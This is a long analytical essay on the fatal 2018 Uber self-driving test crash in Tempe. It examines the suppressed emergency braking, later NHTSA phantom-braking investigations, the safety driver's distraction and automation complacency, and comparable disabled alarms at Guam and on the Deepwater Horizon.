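Waiting the first three-tenths of a second removes seven-eighths of the false alarms but adds 10 mph to the impact speed. The second half of the wait removes only about 30 more of the original 1,000 and adds another 10 mph. On these assumptions, even a designer who trusts the driver to catch 99.9 per cent of hazards would reach the 9 per cent threshold after about two-thirds of a second. Waiting also reduces *M*, because later braking prevents less harm, so the threshold keeps rising. By the end of a long wait, the software may have strong evidence that the hazard is real but too little time for braking to help much.

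False alarms in a real car may fade more slowly, and some do not fade at all. In the comments on his post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton gives the example of a low-resolution radar that picks up bridges and overhead signs as well as stopped cars. A car that braked for everything this radar detected would brake hard at every bridge. Waiting a second does not help because the bridge is still there, and only a better sensor or better software can distinguish it from a stopped car.

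The wait could also vary in length, with the software braking as soon as the evidence passed the threshold. That might take 0.1 seconds for a large, solid object and longer for a faint one. ATG's hold lasted one second for both.

### How much harm false braking does

The best argument for suppressing emergency braking is that false stops injure people. The 25 rear-end crashes in ATG's records are only suggestive evidence of this, because the NTSB does not link them to false braking, and drivers can also rear-end a car that stops properly at a red light.

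Later investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, provide clearer evidence. In May 2024 it opened an inquiry into Zoox, a robotaxi developer, after two motorcyclists hit the backs of its test cars within five days. Zoox described both crashes in the chronology it filed with its recall. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes quickly approached a car from behind as its software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Both cars had a safety driver on board, but this did not prevent the false stops from causing crashes, as ATG's engineers had feared.

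According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist or cyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox updated its software and in March 2025 filed a recall covering 258 vehicles, and NHTSA closed the inquiry at the end of that month. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor.

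Zoox soon had the opposite problem. In May 2025, Carrier Management (2025) reported that a Zoox robotaxi had braked hard but still hit a passenger car. Zoox said the problem arose above 40 mph, when a vehicle edged out of a driveway at right angles to the road. Zoox's cars had braked too readily in some situations and too late in another, which suggests that adjusting a single setting for how cautiously they brake would not have fixed both.

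The inquiry into Cruise, another robotaxi company, was larger. It began in December 2022 with three rear-end collisions and ended in August 2024 with a recall of the software in all 1,194 of Cruise's US cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). It said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, and it linked only eight collisions to the problem.

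These figures allow a rough check on the invented ratio of 10,000 to 1. Cruise's cars had about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events and one injury crash for every 1,900. If a false stop is about as dangerous as one of those events, *F* is 1/1,900 of an injury crash. *M* then equals 10,000*F* if a missed hazard is about five times as bad as one of those injury crashes, which seems reasonable for a pedestrian struck at around 40 mph. But NHTSA counted every hard-braking event, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the estimate could be well off in either direction.

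The same figures show why ATG could not simply let its car brake for everything. At one crash per 760 stops, the 1,000 false stops in the invented example would cause one or two crashes every 50,000 miles, and an injury crash about every 100,000 miles. No company could run a large test fleet for long at that crash rate. It would have to improve the software, find a gentler response, or keep the cars off public roads.

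Milder false braking appears to do much less harm. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla cars, after drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly on an empty road. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents, with no crashes or injuries. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Complaints fell from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026, and in June 2026 the agency closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

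NHTSA states that the fault behind these complaints was in the Tesla driver-assistance features that control the car's speed, such as cruise control and Autopilot, although Automotive Fleet describes the complaints as being about automatic emergency braking. The case is therefore weak evidence about emergency braking, which usually brakes the car much harder, but better evidence about what happens when a car slows moderately for no reason.

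### The same dispute over production cars

Makers of ordinary cars face the same trade-off. In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new light vehicles and sets demanding tests at high speeds. Several carmakers and suppliers objected that a system able to pass the tests would brake falsely more often. Ford said its own study of drivers in Germany had found more rear-end collisions when AEB activated at speed differences above 60 km/h (37 mph), but it supplied no data, and NHTSA could not find the study. The agency replied that one production car, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, had already avoided a stopped or slower car ahead at every speed tested. It also concluded that the industry's main remedy for false alarms was to "detune" AEB at higher speeds, making it respond less.

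The rule has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake at more than about a quarter of a *g* in either test. These tests screen out some well-known mistakes, but a car that braked for no reason every 50 miles could easily pass both.

Carmakers disagreed with NHTSA about when AEB should prevent a crash, but they accepted braking that only made a crash less severe. Their trade association and Toyota asked for tests in which a car must avoid contact at lower speeds but at higher speeds may hit the target after slowing down. A United Nations regulation already requires no contact up to 40 km/h and limits the impact speed above that. Honda argued that AEB should brake only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable, and as late as possible, to avoid interfering with a driver about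 to steer away. ATG's software, by contrast, ruled out hard braking once it calculated that a collision was unavoidable.

The dispute is still open. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA says that current systems still struggle to avoid contact at high speeds and in low light, and asks the public for data on false braking and its dangers. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways". *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, notes that a court challenge to the rule is on hold and that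 the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

### Options between full braking and none

ATG's rule allowed no braking for the hazard during the hold, although milder responses were available. In the threshold formula, a milder response has a smaller *F*, so it makes sense even at a much lower confidence that the hazard is real.

An immediate alert to the driver is the least disruptive option. At one false alarm every 50 miles, a driver at 45 mph would hear a needless alert a little less than once an hour, which is a minor nuisance. But only one alert in 1,000 would be real, so the driver might learn to ignore them. In Tempe, an alert at the start of the hold would have given Vasquez 1.2 seconds to look up, understand what was happening and brake, so it might have achieved little by itself.

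Partial braking does not depend on the driver. If the car had braked at 3 m/s² during the one-second hold, and then at 7 m/s² because the hazard was still there, it would have reached Herzberg at about 32 mph instead of 39, ignoring the limit on jerk. On the risk curve from the insurance institute's researchers, that cuts a pedestrian's risk of death from about 34 to 11 per cent. If the alarm had been false, the car would have lost less than 7 mph before releasing the brakes. Tesla's drivers typically reported larger drops in speed, and NHTSA found no crashes among those reports. Those drivers were mostly on faster roads, though. They could cancel the braking with the accelerator, as could a safety driver in Uber's car.

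Mitigation braking would have been more valuable after a shorter hold, which could still have filtered out many of the brief false alarms.

Templeton's proposal to check for a vehicle close behind also fits the formula, because *F* is close to zero when the road behind is empty. The Zoox and Cruise crashes support the idea, since the danger came from people close behind the car. They also expose a weakness, because the check relies on the same sensors and software that raise the false alarms. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind could make a Zoox car brake hard. Cruise reported that its software sometimes misjudged where a close follower was heading, and that its sensors could lose precision when someone was very near.

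Driving more slowly makes both false alarms and missed hazards less dangerous. At 25 mph, the car travels 11 metres during a one-second wait, compared with 20 metres at 45 mph, and steady braking at 7 m/s² stops it in about 9 metres instead of 29. A pedestrian is also much more likely to survive a collision at 25 mph, and a driver behind has less speed to lose if the car brakes for a false alarm. But the company learns less about how its car behaves on faster roads.

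Templeton argues more broadly that every driver, human or software, has to accept some uncertainty. A car that braked for everyone standing on a kerb would be useless, because people stand on kerbs all the time and seldom step out. He thinks a car should brake more readily when it cannot tell whether something already in the road is a person or a swirl of leaves. In the formula, *p* is low for the person on the kerb and much higher for the unidentified shape in the road. Herzberg was such a shape for several seconds before the software registered an emergency.

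### Testing without the hold

By the time ATG returned to public roads, it had shortened and then removed the hold, and raised the limit on jerk to 20 m/s³. It told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased.

This is meaningful evidence because the old rule had kept most false alarms from causing hard braking. If false alarms had still been common, removing the rule should have noticeably increased hard braking. At a rate of one every 50 miles, ATG would have expected a false alarm after about 50 laps of its new one-mile test loop in Pittsburgh.

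But the cars never exceeded 25 mph on that loop, and speed affects how many false alarms turn into emergencies. If the maximum deceleration was still 7 m/s², a car with the new jerk limit could stop from 25 mph in about 11 metres. A phantom object further away than that would call for ordinary braking at most, and might disappear before the car had slowed much. From 45 mph, the same car needs about 32 metres, so phantoms along nearly three times as much road could trigger an emergency stop. Lidar also captures less detail at a distance. Its pulses spread out, so an object 30 metres away reflects roughly a ninth as many of them as the same object at 10 metres.

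Removing the hold was also only one of many changes. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, which probably prevented some false emergencies as well as real ones. Volvo's own emergency braking was on, and each car carried two employees. ATG attributed the result to removing the hold "coupled with other technical and operational changes". The company drove a single short loop near its headquarters, which its engineers must have known well. The NTSB did not report how many miles the cars covered or how many false alarms they raised.

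So ATG showed that its improved software could do without the hold at 25 mph, but not that the March 2018 software could have done without it at 45 mph. ATG may already have had the data to find out. Its logs recorded when each hold began, as they did on the night of the crash, so its engineers could have counted how many holds on earlier drives had followed a false alarm. The NTSB's reports contain no such count.

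## The safety driver who was expected to brake

ATG's engineers relied on the safety driver to brake hard in an emergency, which required the driver to be watching the road. On the night of the crash, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console.

### Two jobs become one

Safety drivers had to watch the road, keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls, and record unusual events on a dashboard tablet.

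Recording events was distracting. According to the NTSB, drivers "tagged" events outside the car, such as a stopped school bus, as well as odd software behaviour and equipment faults. ATG told them to do this as soon as it was safe. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. If a driver took control, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and the driver was supposed to press one to show whether the situation had been hazardous. ATG was therefore asking drivers to look at a screen just after they had taken over driving.

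When Vasquez joined in the summer of 2017, two people shared this work. According to Wired, the person in the driver's seat called out obstacles and signs, while a colleague in the passenger seat used a laptop to check that the software had detected each one and recorded any errors. The driver had to keep watching the road to call things out, and the colleague could notice if they stopped.

ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. The company told the NTSB that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor, although some employees had heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. The employees' explanation overlaps with the one given to the NTSB, since running more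 cars with the same staff lowers the labour cost of each mile.

Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers in Tempe, told Wired that a person would typically work alone only when testing more mature software. He said his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change to one person per car. Robbie Miller, the operations manager who emailed executives days before the crash, asked them to put a second person back in every car and to shrink the fleet.

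The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified tagging but concluded that the remaining driver had more to do than before. Tagging now meant looking away from the road, and nobody else was in the car to notice a hazard or remind the driver to watch for one.

### Where Vasquez was looking

Investigators measured Vasquez's attention using footage from a camera pointed at the driver's seat. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 per cent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

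Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

In the last three minutes, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it, while the car travelled more than 300 feet. She turned the steering wheel roughly a second after looking up, a reasonably quick response to a surprise, but by then the car was almost touching Herzberg.

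Records from the streaming service Hulu show that *The Voice*, a television talent show, was playing on Vasquez's account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive on public roads. Before the car left the garage, the camera recorded her putting a phone in the bottom of the console. The phone was out of the camera's view there, so the video shows where she looked but not what was on the screen.

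Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her bag, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been looking at a staff messaging program on her work phone, which was on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

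The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers say she was doing something connected with her job. If they are right, that would raise questions about how ATG communicated with drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. But ATG banned drivers from using any hand-held device while driving a test car, and her eyes would have been off the road in either case.

### How long an attentive driver had

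The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The range depends on when the driver would have noticed Herzberg. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was still finishing a bend, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond the lanes they are following. The car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact. Herzberg had just stepped into the left through lane, where a driver on a straight road would normally be looking.

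Investigators calculated that the Volvo needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. They subtracted this from the time remaining, which left the driver 1.9 seconds to react from the end of the bend, or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection. This method slightly understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than a car that keeps its speed. A better estimate uses distance. At 44.8 mph and 0.92 g, the Volvo needed about 73 feet to stop, so it could have travelled 170 feet past the end of the bend, for 2.6 seconds, before the driver braked. The same calculation from the first detection, at 350 feet, gives a little over 4 seconds.

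American road designers usually allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and brake. By that standard, a driver who noticed Herzberg only as the road straightened would have had just enough time. A driver whose foot was already over the pedal should have needed less time, but recognising a person in dark clothes at night might have taken longer.

A driver who reacted more slowly could still have made the crash much less severe. If the driver had begun full braking 3 seconds after leaving the bend, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph instead of 39. On the injury curve used earlier, that lowers the general risk of death from about 34 per cent to 5 per cent. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash "or mitigate[d] the impact" therefore seems sound, even if avoiding it was less certain.

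The Tempe police calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching, Wired reports, and called the crash "entirely avoidable". Days after the crash, their chief had said it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving.

In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. On his website, Visual Expert, he criticises the police for ignoring evidence that people supervising a self-driving car perform worse than people driving an ordinary one. That is a fair criticism of a calculation based on ordinary driving, and it raises the question of how well a person in Vasquez's position could have been expected to watch the road.

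### Why people stop watching

The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The agency cited evidence from air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

One of the experiments it cites is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked the engine gauges for faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

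After about 20 minutes, the people with unchanging automation caught about a third of the faults the system missed, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose automation kept changing. But when participants only had to monitor the gauges, they caught missed faults very efficiently under both conditions. This suggests that people neglect a dependable machine mainly when something else competes for their attention. In Uber's cars, the tablet drew the driver's attention by design, and a phone drew it more strongly.

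*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reported a test-track study of 76 drivers, whose task was closer to supervising a car on a road at night than watching gauges on a screen is. Each driver supervised a very reliable self-driving car for about half an hour, then met a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in its path that the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but these drivers still expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

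That result weakens the assumption that watching the road would have been enough. An attentive safety driver in Tempe might have seen Herzberg in time but waited to see whether the software would slow down. Waiting would have been consistent with ATG's instruction to step in only when a collision was imminent. But the drivers on the test track were not trained professionals, while ATG's drivers had practised taking over from a car programmed to make mistakes.

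Google found the same problem outside the laboratory. In 2013 it let employees commute in its self-driving cars on condition that they watched the road. Wired reports that they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept on the motorway. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that would not need a person to take over.

Vasquez had plenty of time to become used to the car. According to the NTSB, she had driven the Tempe loop 73 times with the ADS on and had spent 152 hours in self-driving mode altogether. Uber's drivers told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate when the cars often did alarming things.

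But ATG's cars were unreliable. In March 2018, the company was struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, or about one intervention per lap of the loop. On the night of the crash, Vasquez had to take over once in 39 minutes, for about ten seconds. Most interventions were probably minor, so a driver could have grown used to correcting the car without ever having to save a life. This may be the worst kind of practice, because the driver learns that mistakes are common and harmless.

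In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk explain that the danger from a test car depends on how often the software fails multiplied by how often the supervisor fails to correct it. The supervisor may become worse at correcting failures as the software improves.

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and these mistakes keep its driver alert enough to catch 99.9 per cent of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until the car makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 98 per cent. One mistake now gets through every 50,000 miles, so the car is twice as dangerous even though it makes a tenth as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer cannot assume that testing becomes safer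 as the software improves.

### What a human backup needs

A person can be relied on for emergency braking only if they are paying attention, learn of the danger, have time to respond, and can override the software.

ATG let its drivers take over by touching any of the controls. This switched the ADS off, so it could not have counteracted Vasquez's braking. The instruction not to intervene merely because the software had made an error limited her discretion somewhat, but it would not have stopped an attentive driver from braking for a pedestrian.

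ATG's alert came too late to act on, so the driver had to notice the danger unaided. A driver who was watching the road might have noticed it before the software did.

Herzberg was visible for several seconds, which gave the safety driver more time to react than a sudden hazard would have.

The driver's attention was the weakest part of the design, because everything else depended on it and ATG did little to maintain it. The hovering posture was meant to keep drivers alert, but nothing in the car checked whether they held it. ATG also let drivers spend up to ten hours per shift at the wheel and required a break only after four and a half. Fatigue probably played no part in Vasquez's case, since she had been driving for less than 40 minutes and the NTSB found no sign of it. But long shifts on the same loop made it harder for hundreds of drivers to stay vigilant.

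Vasquez was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving that night, so there would have been about a one in three chance that she was looking away when a hazard needed an immediate response. In the earlier example of the braking trade-off, suppressing emergency braking made sense only if the driver caught more than 90 per cent of real hazards, which a driver who looked away this often could not be relied on to do.

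### What ATG knew about its drivers

Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG used video from the inward-facing cameras to identify 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy classed any physical use of a phone at the wheel as a critical violation that would lead to dismissal.

The true number was probably higher, because managers seldom checked. ATG told the NTSB that its spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate what share of drivers used their phones. A supervisor told Wired that the company did not watch drivers live because it did not want them to feel spied on.

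Two of the drivers who lost their jobs also spoke to Wired. Adam Caplinger took a photograph at a red light in Pittsburgh on his first day alone in the car, and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he had not remembered. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster warning Tempe's drivers not to use their phones, lost his job for photographing a plane's vapour trail. Both said they would not have done it with a colleague in the car.

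Both men were explaining why they were fired, so they are not neutral witnesses. Caplinger's account is still useful because he had been willing to report himself and was surprised by the video. A company cannot rely on drivers to police themselves if they do not notice how often they look away.

The NTSB found no evidence that ATG had ever reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, and no colleague had reported her. Investigators therefore could not say whether she had behaved this way on earlier shifts. If she had, even a few minutes of footage would probably have shown it, since she looked down about every eight seconds at the end of her last drive.

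ATG changed the safety driver's job before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car again and renamed them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat no longer had to tag events and could sit there for at most four hours per shift, with a break after two. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

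Such a chime might have made a difference in Tempe. The NTSB does not give the threshold, but if the chime had sounded after three seconds, it would have interrupted Vasquez's last look away from the road about three seconds before impact. She would then have had around 1.7 seconds to find Herzberg and start braking hard enough to stop. That is not much time, but braking a little late would still have reduced the impact speed. The chime would also have sounded several times in the preceding minutes, and a supervisor would have learned of a driver who kept setting it off.

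### How blame fell on one person

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It found that ATG's failures in risk assessment, oversight of drivers and measures against complacency contributed to the crash and resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a factor.

The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He blamed complacency for both Vasquez's behaviour and ATG's decision to take the second person out of the car. He wrote "Trust but verify!" about the unused cameras.

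By then, prosecutors had ruled out charges against the company. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not explain her reasoning. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat could or should have seen, since the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

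Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash and later settled with her parents and son. Wired reports that the daughter said the first settlement was in the low millions of dollars.

Maricopa County prosecutors took their evidence against Vasquez to a grand jury in August 2020, which indicted her for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument. She faced four to eight years in prison. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, dates the charge to 15 September.

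The case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Newsday explains that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. A full term would have ended in July 2026.

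The outcome was milder than the original charge, but Vasquez is the only person prosecutors charged over Herzberg's death. Wired describes a recorded call in which a technical manager at Uber told the lead detective that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and that the company had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road.

### Responsibility and foreseeability

At the sentencing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The evidence for this view is strong. Vasquez knew the rule, had trained for people stepping into the road, and would probably have had time to brake. Her inattention was also more than a lapse during a dull drive, because she put her phone in the console before leaving the garage and the show was streaming before the ADS took over for the stretch that ended in the crash.

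Other drivers made the same distinction. Beltran, who had lost his job over a photograph, rejected any comparison with Vasquez and told Wired that her conduct was "like going above and beyond not doing your job." Someone who takes a paid job keeping other people safe has a duty to do it even when it is boring, as a lifeguard does at a quiet pool.

Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued in court that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

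Green makes the fullest version of this argument. He agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. He asks why the inattentive person is the probable cause, and the company that put her in that position only a contributor, if inattention is a normal and predictable result of supervising a reliable machine. ATG had months to reduce the risk, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had, but Green thinks investigators tend to blame the last person who could have prevented an accident because that person is closest to it in time.

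Some of his argument goes too far. He says that nobody could watch the same road with complete attention for 73 laps, which is surely true, but the laps were spread over months and the charge against Vasquez did not depend on an occasional lapse. He also says she could expect a timely request to take over, as in a car with "Level 3" automation, which the industry defines as a system that drives by itself until it needs the person's help. But ATG required its drivers to monitor the road constantly and act without waiting for a request.

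*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* also describes the car as Level 3, and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That question applies to the final second, but a driver who was looking ahead could have seen Herzberg in the several seconds before that.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish names the pattern that worries these critics. She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and its makers. Vasquez partly fits this description. She had no say over the braking rule, the late alert or the number of people in the car. But she had full control of the brakes, which makes her a less sympathetic example than an operator whom a machine has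 overruled or misled.

Jack Stilgoe, in *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020), treats Herzberg's death as the result of an experiment on public roads that involved other road users without their consent. Carl Macrae, in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), uses the NTSB's evidence to trace the risk to structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources. Both approaches make it harder to explain the crash by the safety driver's conduct alone, though neither shows that her conduct was acceptable.

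The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A court has to decide whether a particular person behaved much worse than she should have, and Vasquez admitted to endangerment. But a developer that puts 254 people in its cars for thousands of hours has to plan for some of them looking away, however clear the rules are. If its design depends on none of them doing so at the wrong moment, it will eventually fail. Punishing the driver afterwards may deter others, but it does not change whether the car brakes for a pedestrian.

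ATG's responsibility is also greater because of what it knew. It had caught 18 drivers using phones, it had cameras it rarely checked, and a manager had asked it to restore the second person. Its engineers still relied on the driver to brake when their software would not. The NTSB named the driver as the cause and the company as a contributor, which is defensible if "probable cause" means the last failure that could have been prevented. But that wording puts too much emphasis on the driver to be a good guide to preventing the next crash. The Board seems to have recognised this, since none of its six recommendations concerns Vasquez and all of them ask companies or governments to manage the risk better.

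### Rules and practice for test drivers since then

Regulators moved slowly on those recommendations. Pennsylvania's voluntary guidance of July 2018, influenced by the Tempe crash, called for a second person in any car tested above 25 mph unless the driver had enhanced training. Arizona still had no special conditions for tests with a person on board when the NTSB finished its report. The Board asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from developers and check whether they monitored their drivers' attention. In January 2025, NHTSA instead proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme of review and oversight. Practice has also moved away from the arrangement in Tempe. When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it placed an employee in the front passenger seat, who could tell the car to stop but could not steer or brake like an ordinary driver. In January 2026, it began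 giving some rides there with no employee in the car, leaving emergency braking on those rides entirely to the software.

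## Other safeguards switched off because of false alarms

ATG's engineers suppressed the car's emergency braking because they feared false alarms, and relied on a person to make up for it. A single crash cannot show how often designers make this choice. Some idea comes from two earlier disasters, at Guam's airport in 1997 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, and from AI agents that ask a person's permission before they act. Each case can be compared with Tempe on what the safeguard did, what problems its false alarms caused, who switched it off, what remained in its place, and what happened next.

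### The altitude warning at Guam

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, crashed into Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the runway at Guam, at 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that normally guides pilots down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. The captain went below two of the minimum altitudes too early.

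Guam's air traffic controllers had a system for catching this mistake, the minimum safe altitude warning, which compared an aircraft's height with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft was too low, or soon would be, the system used a sound and a message on the radar screen to alert a controller, who could then warn the crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, installed it in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles.

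Controllers believed many of the alerts were false. In 1993, FAA technicians developed software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. According to the NTSB, the Guam control centre submitted the change and the FAA's regional office approved it as a temporary solution. The change took effect in February 1995 and left the warning working only in a ring one mile wide. The ring covered less than 4 per cent of the original area and was far from the runway.

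The FAA could not give investigators its specific reasons for the change, and the NTSB's report does not include a count of the earlier false alerts. Within 17 days of the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings and restored the full warning. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which is the best guide to the earlier rate. At that rate, there would have been roughly 16,000 during the two and a half years when the warning was off.

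Each false alert did much less harm than a car braking hard in traffic, because a controller only had to look at the screen and perhaps make a radio call. By the threshold calculation used for braking, a response this easy is worthwhile even if very few alerts are real. The more serious problem is that controllers may learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong.

The temporary fix lasted because nobody had to decide whether to keep it. FAA evaluators noted in July 1995 that the warning was off, but they classed this as "informational", so it required no follow-up. Their next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

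The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) describes how the remaining protections failed. The controller was supposed to keep watching the flight on radar after handing it over to the airport tower, but he did not. A second, cruder warning system put a silent alert on his other screen only 6 seconds before impact. The 747's ground proximity system called out "minimums" 12 seconds before impact, and if the crew had started to climb then, they would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The first officer called for a climb 6 seconds later, and the captain responded too late.

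In a simulation with the original settings, the blocked warning activated 64 seconds before impact. The controller would have had to contact the tower, which had no working radar display, and the tower would have had to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for this. Its conclusion assumes the controller would have acted promptly on an alarm that was usually false.

The Board named the crew's errors as the probable cause and listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning as a contributing factor. It later criticized ATG's braking rule less severely, saying only that the rule increased the risks of testing. Suppressing the warning at Guam was also more clearly a mistake, because the false alarms did little harm and the FAA restored the warning in less than three weeks once it tried.

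### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 of the 126 people on board died. Three months later, Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the rig's general alarm had been "inhibited". He said managers had not wanted false alarms to wake the crew at night, according to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010).

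WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reported that the system was still monitoring the rig for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, but that its sirens and lights would not come on automatically. Williams said he had discovered this about a year before the explosion and asked about it. Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig* quotes him as saying that people from the rig's installation manager down wanted to avoid false alarms, and adds that the captain had agreed to the setting.

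gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, an article on a maritime news site, disputes both the word "disabled" and the motive. It argues that inhibiting an alarm turned off only the automatic response. The watch on the bridge still got the alert and could sound the general alarm by hand. On this account, the rig did not need an automatic siren because trained people were always on watch, and the crew's sleep was not the reason. The article does add that preventing a "cry wolf scenario" would have been justification enough. In a separate review, gCaptain gives examples of places where automatic alarms would be a nuisance, such as a welding shop full of smoke or a cabin where steam from a shower might set off a detector.

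Transocean, which owned the rig and employed Williams, also disagreed with him. According to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, and part of an inspection report from that April that found no gas detectors inhibited. Transocean's own investigation concluded in 2011 that the general alarm was activated and the marine crew took appropriate emergency action, MarineLink reported.

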